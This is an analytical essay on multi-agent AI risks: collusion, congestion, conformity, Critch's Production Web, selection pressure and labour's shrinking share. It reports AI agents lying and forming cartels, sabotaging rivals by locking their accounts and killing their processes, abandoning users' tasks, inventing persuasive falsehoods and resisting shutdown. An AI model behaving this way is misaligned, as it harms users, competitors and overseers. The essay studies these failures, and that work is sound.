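Collusion was strongest among a few similar sellers and almost disappeared with five. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues cite similar evidence from real markets, where Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors used them. Anthropic saw collusion in games with up to eight sellers, but its experiments used different models and rules, so the results are hard to compare.

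The way a seller connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two arrangements. In the first, agents set a price every round after seeing the full record, including their rivals' prices, and could keep prices high. In the second, agents received only a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. When agents of the second kind competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who looked only at the model and its prompt could therefore miss what determines whether prices stay high.

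Pricing experiments come closest to the case of the shops whose loyal agents form a cartel. The match is weaker when the agents openly agree on minimum prices, because price-fixing is illegal in many countries and an owner may not want to risk prosecution. An agent that only matches a publicly visible price is harder to fault.

Training can also make an agent more likely to collude. Anderson describes a simulated vending business in which Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude on business tasks and to withstand hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. At least in that case, changing the individual agent was enough to stop the cartels.

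### Many copies making the same choice

Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents that could write a short story about anything repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

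Such habits are harmless until the agents need the same scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

This resembles the case of the fishing firms on their lake. Once the others are flooding the queue, an agent that limits its requests may never get its job through. But the ratio is a poor measure of the damage, because many of the requests were presumably repeats and the system could have accepted only a limited number of jobs even from well-behaved agents. The figure also comes from a single run. A considerate agent might have foreseen the congestion, so the episode may partly reflect poor judgement that a test of one agent could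 reveal.

A fault in one agent is more dangerous when the others are similar, because they are likely to share it. In a repeated game where agents could talk to one another and gain by cooperating, Anthropic found that they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined the rewards for everyone. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It still expects them to vary less than people do.

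### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic made conflict unavoidable. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

Agents running on every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Agents locked their rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some runs ended when one agent forced the others out, and others ended when all but one gave up. With Mythos 5, the newest of the large models in the test, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time.

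No agent could have carried out its instructions without defeating the other two, so their principals caused part of the conflict, but the sabotage was the agents' own doing. An employee who found a colleague rewriting the same program would normally ask a manager before locking the colleague's account. The large difference between models also suggests that developers can reduce this kind of misconduct by changing the agents, even without changing the situation.

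General capability does not seem to be enough, however. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A truce can also go against users' instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In some other truces, agents asked a person to decide, which here would have left the choice with the users.

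### Preferences that appear only in company

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied agents whose goals did not conflict. In the main experiments, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions never mentioned a wider group. Even so, the whole population usually settled on one letter, as people settle on a greeting.

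When the agents could choose only Q or M, they showed no clear preference at first. Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But populations of all four models tested came to favour one of the two letters.

The bias came from how agents responded to earlier meetings. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its next partner played M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, although the two rates would have been equal if the letters were interchangeable. By the third meeting, this and similar differences had raised the overall share of M to 56 per cent, and later meetings reinforced the lead.

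Each agent therefore had the bias, but it did not show in an agent with no history. A tester could find it by giving one agent various invented histories, but would have to watch a group to learn which histories were likely to arise and how far a small preference would grow.

The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that when asked, models described a game with one partner, whereas most research on the game concerns populations. They also found that a committed minority could overturn a settled convention, which would not happen if agents were reproducing a memorised result. These are good replies, but they do not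 rule out that training data shaped how the agents responded to each history of play.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a stronger social influence by showing agents what everyone else thought. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose between two positions, A and B. Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing A closely followed

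P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, m is 0 and the agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only about 6 per cent of the time, so the group stays with B although every member leans slightly towards A. If h were 0.5 in the same group, the agent would choose A about 23 per cent of the time. That is more than the 10 per cent who support A at the start, so the group would gradually return to A.

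De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They estimated that groups could get stuck on the side they did not lean towards for over 60 per cent of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30 per cent with the version of ChatGPT they tested. But Gemma groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first.

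De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, but by "aligned" they mean only that a group holds the opinion its model favours by default. The pairs of opinions included cats against dogs and globalism against nationalism, and neither pair has an answer that people in general want. The experiment shows that a majority can override a model's leaning, which would matter for safety if the leaning were a refusal to cause harm. Researchers can again measure each agent's tendency to conform by testing it alone with a made-up list of opinions.

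Groups can also fail to use information that their members have. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. With most models, the majority chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 groups reached about 85 per cent. All four agents had the goal of choosing correctly, so the errors came from failing to share and weigh evidence, as often happens in human groups.

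The best-known case outside such experiments is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents. However, Simon (2026) notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that some agents declined to join, and Anderson thinks those that joined may already have been misbehaving.

### From a few dozen agents to an economy

Most of these groups had between 3 and 50 members. In one of the larger experiments at Anthropic, 80 agents worked on a game for 12 hours. An economy has millions of participants who deal with one another for decades. Group size can change the result in either direction. Adding sellers weakened collusion in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but shared biases grew stronger with more agents in the letter-matching game.

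In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined this second effect using words instead of letters. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" when it had no history, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Two agents were enough to make the outcome certain for one pair of words, while chance still affected the outcome for another pair in populations of about 10,000. An experiment with 24 agents could therefore miss a bias that would almost certainly appear in a large population.

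The method lets researchers study larger groups without running every agent, but it assumes that all the agents use the same model and meet at random. But companies buy different AI systems, choose their suppliers and stop dealing with partners who cheat them. Anthropic notes that agents in its experiments have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Real markets also have customers who leave, firms that go bankrupt and regulators who step in. Some of these would correct the failures seen in the laboratory, while others could make them worse, for example if the surviving firms were those whose agents behaved most ruthlessly.

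Results about particular models also go out of date quickly. In the game-building experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, most of which were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the first to work on shared files and still get most of its changes merged. A failure rate measured in one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, although agents will still have an incentive to flood a crowded queue or keep prices high.

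Experiments with a few dozen agents are enough to show that testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave among others, and to find out which conditions make the difference. They cannot show how often an economy would fail in the same way. None of these experiments included people whose income or political influence depended on being needed, so they provide very little evidence about gradual disempowerment.

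## Competition that continues whichever firms or machines take part

In the experiments with groups of AI agents, researchers chose the participants and could replace any misbehaving ones. But in a market, a rival can take the customers of a firm that holds back, so correcting one firm or AI system may leave the overall result unchanged. The AI researcher Andrew Critch based his concept of robust agent-agnostic processes on this possibility. Readers of his 2021 post immediately disputed whether the concept describes anything more than misaligned AI.

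### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers can change places and still arrive. Whoever is in front tends to choose the group's path. Critch adds that the easiest way to keep one person from going to the restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

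Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that a process is agent-agnostic when the roles in it, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular agents. To understand a market failure, he would check whether the market has monopolies, unions and an independent regulator before asking what any one firm did.

The concept also covers processes outside markets. In another of Critch's examples, two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to respond to an attack with total destruction. The machines retaliate on their own in one version, while in another human officers have orders to retaliate when the machines signal an attack. A false alarm leads to catastrophe either way, because both countries rely on threats to stay safe. Some of these processes are useful. Critch approves of a proposal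 by Clark and Hadfield for a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish a method that lets software understand language and make plans. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, programs that study a firm's finances and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate their management, sometimes including the chief executive.

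The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually they need no outside suppliers. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

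At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the firms now pay one another in digital currencies that regulators cannot trace, and even their own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Competition law offers little help because it targets harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

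Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too and keep up with the firms, and governments demand regular reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, the economy fills within months with programs that make business deals on their own. They win public favour by giving away houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. The speed and order of events vary, but in every version firms that automate outcompete those that do not, and people lose control as automation advances.

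Critch thinks that a process this robust probably contains a control loop, like a heating system whose thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that slows down to consult its staff loses orders to a faster one, and total production continues much as before. This correction keeps the economy on course for ever faster production, though nobody chose that target. If the loop is strong enough, an observer can predict that machines will replace people even without knowing which jobs will go first.

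It is unclear how strong the loop would be. One reviewer, who has every researcher they mentor study the post, thought its stories assumed too readily that businesses always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automated firms. Competition can also raise safety standards, and Critch cites work by Hunt on such "races to the top".

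Critch offers two explanations of how the story ends. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity, and none of them was the main cause. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to increase production gradually excluded people from control and eventually led to their extinction. He considers the two compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the same body, but each points to a different remedy. The remedy for the first is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. For the second, it is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give firms better ways to cooperate. Critch thinks both remedies are arguably necessary, but acknowledges that it is not yet clear what level of pressure would be tolerable.

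### How fast selection can work

An invented example shows how quickly competition could change an economy. Suppose automated firms start with 1 per cent of output and grow 30 per cent a year, while firms under human supervision produce the other 99 per cent and grow 5 per cent a year. After t years, the ratio of automated to supervised output is

(1/99) × (1.30/1.05)^t.

If automated firms start with 1 per cent of all output and grow 30 per cent a year while other firms grow 5 per cent, they will produce half of all output after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30/1.05), or about 21.5 years. If a tax or a safety rule held their growth to 10 per cent, it would take about 99 years.

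| Years from the start | Automated share at 30% growth | Automated share at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 42% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 86% | 3.9% |

The same arithmetic shows why Critch doubts that action against particular firms would be enough. If a regulator closed half the automated firms on the first day and the rest kept growing at 30 per cent a year, automated firms would reach half of output only about three years later. Making supervision cheaper would help much more. If supervised firms could grow 25 per cent a year while automated firms grew 30 per cent, the automated firms would need about 117 years to reach half of output.

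The example assumes that supervised firms never imitate automated ones, that the law does not change and that growth rates stay constant. None of these assumptions is likely to hold for decades. Imitation would spread automation faster, as it does in the Production Web, and new laws could slow it. Automated firms could hardly keep growing at 30 per cent once they ran short of customers or energy. The example also assumes that supervision slows growth, but a supervised firm might grow faster by avoiding expensive mistakes.

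Even if all the assumptions held, selection would show which firms grow but not whom they serve. When the automated firms reach half of output, the supervised firms are producing almost three times as much as at the start, so nobody needs to have become poorer. The automated firms might also be paying all their profits to human owners. People would lose only if something else happened, such as the automated firms outbidding them for land and energy, using their wealth to gain political power, or ceasing to serve their owners.

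### Would an aligned firm harm its shareholders?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the last of these possibilities in the comments. He asked why a company would maximise production for its own sake if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned firm, he argued, would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, because that would earn money for its owners, but it would then use the money as they wished. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as the firms in the story work to build factories. Christiano concluded that the Production Web is dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection.

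Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small imperfections can build up. For instance, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero. He described a board that holds regular meetings with its AI chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch thinks this is partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

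Christiano considers this chief executive plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants, which is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement is partly about what an AI must do to count as "aligned". An AI that skips meetings on request is following an instruction, but it isn't serving its directors in any useful sense if it knowingly continues on a course that leads to their deaths. Critch's example explains why boards might give up some control, but not why an AI that still cared about them would let that loss of control become fatal.

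Another commenter asked why the AI chief executives could not negotiate an agreement themselves. If each served its board and could see where the competition was leading, many would have reason to propose a slower pace. Christiano accepted that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. But the AI systems in the story are very good at making deals, so Critch needs to explain why they would fail to make the one that matters most to their owners.

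Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how far looking after people would hold an organisation back. Critch feared that organisations that seek only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also value other things. Christiano thought this advantage would be very small. He compared a world that saves 99 per cent of its income with one person who saves 95 per cent, and estimated that the person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by nearer a third, which strengthens his point. Either way, the person would end up thousands of times richer. If the high savers' wealth grew 30 per cent a year, as the automated firms do in the selection example, this person's would grow almost 29 per cent. The gap would be about 1 percentage point, compared with 25 in that example.

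Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but expected trouble before then. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction begins to use AI aligned with it to pursue efficiency above everything else. The change is too gradual to alarm the leaders of either culture, but it eventually makes the first culture strong enough to threaten the second. The second then lets a similar faction grow in order to keep up. Critch argued that the two factions would cooperate better with each other than the two cultures do, because the factions share a simple goal.

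Christiano asked for a concrete case of such cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese competitors would lose business, so competition would favour firms that didn't share it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained. That is possible, but such a deal is ordinary and doesn't show that firms would cooperate against human interests more easily than governments could cooperate to protect those interests.

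Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, expected governments to intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced over 40 per cent of the world's output, and these countries already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. A few powerful governments with that information could slow down and would have a strong reason to agree to do so. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would still knowingly take enormous risks. Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control at 10 per cent or more, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power. These were personal estimates, not derived from a model.

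By the end of the discussion, Critch agreed with Rohin Shah that the story would stop being plausible if people largely solved either alignment or coordination. This concession is important because it means the Production Web does not show that people would die out even if every AI system were well aligned. The participants still disagreed about how much would have to be sacrificed to preserve human values under competition, and whether more researchers should work on alignment or on cooperation.

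Christiano's objection also holds only for people who own shares. A firm can serve its shareholders perfectly and do nothing for people without capital, and ownership matters more as wages disappear. Even shareholders can lose if a firm pursues a higher share price rather than their interests. One commenter gave the example of a company that becomes more valuable by poisoning the society its shareholders live in. A firm that served its owners' interests would consider the harm to them, but it might still ignore the harm to their neighbours.

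### Selection among AI systems

Competition could make misalignment more common by changing which AI systems people build and use. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this is likely because natural selection can act on nonliving things too. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions it needs: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Firms adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and popular systems attract more users and imitators.

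Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies keep the trait unchanged, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which each variant multiplies, bars mark averages, and Cov(w, z) measures how much the trait and the growth factor vary together. In the selection example, z is 1 for automated output and 0 for supervised output. The covariance is then 0.002475 and the average growth factor is 1.0525, so the automated share rises by about 0.24 percentage points in the first year. The equation applies equally to good and bad traits, so honesty will spread if customers reward honest systems.

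The argument therefore needs the further premise that harmful traits help AI systems spread. Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should sometimes earn more. Systems that are hard to switch off are also likely to last longer. Hendrycks expects less altruistic systems to outcompete the altruistic ones that some developers build.

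His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have acquired abilities their developers did not expect. This shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but it is weaker evidence about alignment, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what its principal wants.

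*Selfish* is also a very broad term in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, applies it to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems. An AI that did this exactly as its developer asked would still be selfish in this sense.

Even if people decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed, they may not end up with obedient ones. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. When AI systems know more than their users, training based on users' approval can reward the systems for saying what users already believe. Buyers can select for honesty only if they can recognise it and prefer it to whatever they gain from dishonesty.

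### Training AI to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether rewarding AI systems for winning customers, voters and readers makes them less honest. They took the name from Scott Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

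For every training item, the model wrote two versions. Another AI model then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who explained their reactions and chose the version they preferred. In the simpler method, El and Zou trained the model on the version that won the most votes. This is selection on a small scale, since the versions vary and the model learns to resemble the winners. In the second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

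El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals before simulated audiences. They used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content, and its judgements matched hand labels in 88 of 100 examples. The table gives results for the second training method. Its second column shows how far each trained model's win rate exceeded 50 per cent, the average expected of an untrained model.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
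|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, another changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common in both models. The main exception was Llama on social media, which attracted more readers while spreading less disinformation.

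Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 14 per cent rise, the share of Llama's pitches with false claims grew by only about a third of a percentage point, while its win rate rose by almost 6 points. False claims can therefore explain only a small part of the higher win rate. A seller that checked every pitch and discarded any with false claims could probably keep most of the gain.

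Training also made Llama more persuasive to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions 520 times (56 per cent), which was close to the result with the simulated audience. This result doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, since so few of the descriptions contained any.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The models again became more persuasive. On average, false product claims rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent in relative terms, but election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. These results suggest that competitive success can erode alignment, depending on the task, the model and the audience, so the paper's conclusion that it "consistently erodes alignment" is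 too strong.

The false claims are a single-AI alignment problem, because El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Populist language is harder to classify, since a candidate may want it even if it is bad for public debate. El and Zou count it as misaligned because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people. Their experiment also leaves out much of a real market, including rivals who might expose a lie and customers who might discover it and stop buying. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish fabrication because they know things from outside the exchange.

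Developers can sometimes train such behaviour away, as Anthropic did with the Claude agents that had formed cartels in a simulated vending business. Competition affects whether they choose to. If honesty is only a small disadvantage, as the sales results suggest, a developer can remove most of the false claims without falling far behind its competitors. But each firm has a reason to tolerate dishonesty if it gives a large advantage and customers cannot detect it, even if all the firms would prefer an honest market.

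Restrictions by one AI company may not be enough to stop this competition. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media. A campaign that was also rejected could instead download and train an open model, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

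## How economies and states come to serve people, and what automation changes

Competition may push firms to automate, but whether this harms people depends on why the economy serves them now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the main reason is that firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An institution that neglects the people it needs eventually harms itself, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably well off even if nobody in charge cares about them. If machines could fill all these roles, that reason would disappear.

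### Wages, spending and production

Firms pay wages, workers spend them on things they want, and firms compete for that spending by hiring workers to make what sells. This loop gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and it has no moral limits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human demand also sustains human trafficking.

Automation would weaken people's explicit influence. A strike costs an employer little if machines can do the work, and an industry that people avoid working in because they think it's harmful could use AI instead. But Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, because the everyday choices of shoppers and workers determine most of what the economy produces. This influence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

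Earlier machines left the loop intact because they took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and the displaced workers could move to jobs that machines could not do. Economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI could be different because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. For example, a person using a calculator still has to know which sums to do, while AI systems can increasingly work that out and do the sums as well.

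Laws and expectations could speed up the change. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety rules when they hire people, but face few similar requirements when they use AI. Students and firms may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Fewer people would then have those skills, which would make AI still more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues call this reinforcing loop anticipatory disinvestment.

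Rising wages would not show that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. One explanation is that while some essential tasks still need people, machines make the rest of the work more productive, which raises the value of an hour of human work. Once too few such tasks remain to employ everyone, workers must compete with machines, and their pay cannot stay far above what a machine costs. The collapse depends on assuming that machines will eventually do everything. If customers kept paying extra for human nurses, teachers or musicians, some wages would hold up.

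### What the American figures show

Kulveit and colleagues support their picture with two figures for the United States. They put labour's share of gross domestic product (GDP) at about 60 per cent, "remarkably stable" for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP. The table uses newer versions of both series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* and *Shares of gross domestic product*.

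| Year | Labour's share of US GDP | Consumer spending as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| 1970 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| 1990 | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| 2001 | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| 2010 | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| 2023 | 56.8% | 67.7% |

Both figures are roughly right, but neither is as steady as the argument implies. The labour series starts in 1950, so it cannot support a claim about a whole century. It stayed above 60 per cent until 2008 and reached its lowest point in 2023, the latest year available. Consumer spending was close to 60 per cent of GDP from the early 1950s to the end of the 1970s and rose later.

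Since 1970, labour's share has fallen by about 8 percentage points while consumer spending has risen by about 7. Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce what households can buy unless governments redistribute far more than they do now. Spending has not fallen with labour's share so far because households also live on pensions, dividends, government payments and borrowing, and because the official consumption figure includes medical care that public programmes pay for. But these other sources of income only had to make up for a modest fall in labour's share, and would have far more to replace if wages nearly disappeared.

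The Second World War shows how quickly production can shift away from consumers. Consumer spending fell to 48.4 per cent of GDP in 1944, when the government was buying weapons on a huge scale, and was back at 64.8 per cent by 1947. The wartime government still needed its citizens to work and fight, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy whose biggest buyers don't need people at all.

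More recent statistics show labour's share of US income at record lows. Workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The same measure was 65 per cent in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of income across the whole economy that quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

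These percentages are defined differently, so the gap between 49.6 per cent and the 60 per cent in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not show that workers have lost ten points. The business measure leaves out government, where pay makes up most of the recorded output. The 49.6 per cent figure includes government but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls. After inflation, hourly compensation rose by 0.7 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Much of the difference went to owners. The annual rate of corporate profits increased by $206 billion in that quarter and $384 billion in the one before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Spending has become more unequal too. The economist Mark Zandi told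 Fortune (2026) that households earning $200,000 or more spent 4 per cent more after inflation in the year to early 2026, while the bottom 80 per cent spent no more.

The fall in labour's share of GDP looks like an early stage of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, but AI is probably not the main cause. About two thirds of the fall between 2001 and 2023 had happened by 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may be adding to the decline now, but economists cannot separate its effect from the others using national totals.

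### How much paid work AI can do

A more direct way to measure the threat to wages is to give AI systems work that people have been paid to do. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort and two other leading models about 21 per cent.

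The best score has therefore risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The index covers only self-contained projects that people can deliver over the internet, so a score of 41 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs. It excludes work such as nursing or repairing a roof, and much of what office workers do, including dealing with clients and colleagues over long periods.

Still, AI can reduce the demand for human work long before it succeeds every time. In an invented example, a client can pay a freelancer $200 for a project, or first let an AI try for $10 and pay someone $30 to check the result. If the AI fails, she still has to pay the freelancer $200. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying the AI first would cost her an average of $235 per project, so she would go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3 per cent, it would cost about $157. Trying the AI first saves money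 only when its success rate is above 20 per cent, so AI could improve for years without affecting freelancers and then start to take their work quite suddenly.

If every client did this, clients would have to order about 70 per cent more projects for freelancers to do as many as before. Lower costs would lead to some extra orders, and some freelancers could earn money as checkers. Whether that is enough will vary by trade. A firm that needs one set of accounts a year won't order a second just because it is cheap, while a games studio might commission many more animations.

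### A larger economy and the same income

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer, but their share of resources and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing.

Some hypothetical numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a large group of people earns 80 per cent of all wages and 10 per cent of capital income (income from owning things such as shares, land and machines). Now suppose automation triples total output and halves total wages.

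| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| All wages | 60 | 30 |
| All capital income | 40 | 270 |
| The group's wages | 48 | 24 |
| The group's capital income | 4 | 27 |
| The group's total income | 52 | 51 |
| The group's share of output | 52% | 17% |

The group's income barely changes, so its members might not notice much in their own budgets. But everyone else's income rises from 48 to 249, so the group's share of all income falls from more than half to about a sixth. With this relative disempowerment, firms that once designed most products for the group's members would find better customers elsewhere, and the group would have far less money, relative to everyone else, to support a strike or a political campaign.

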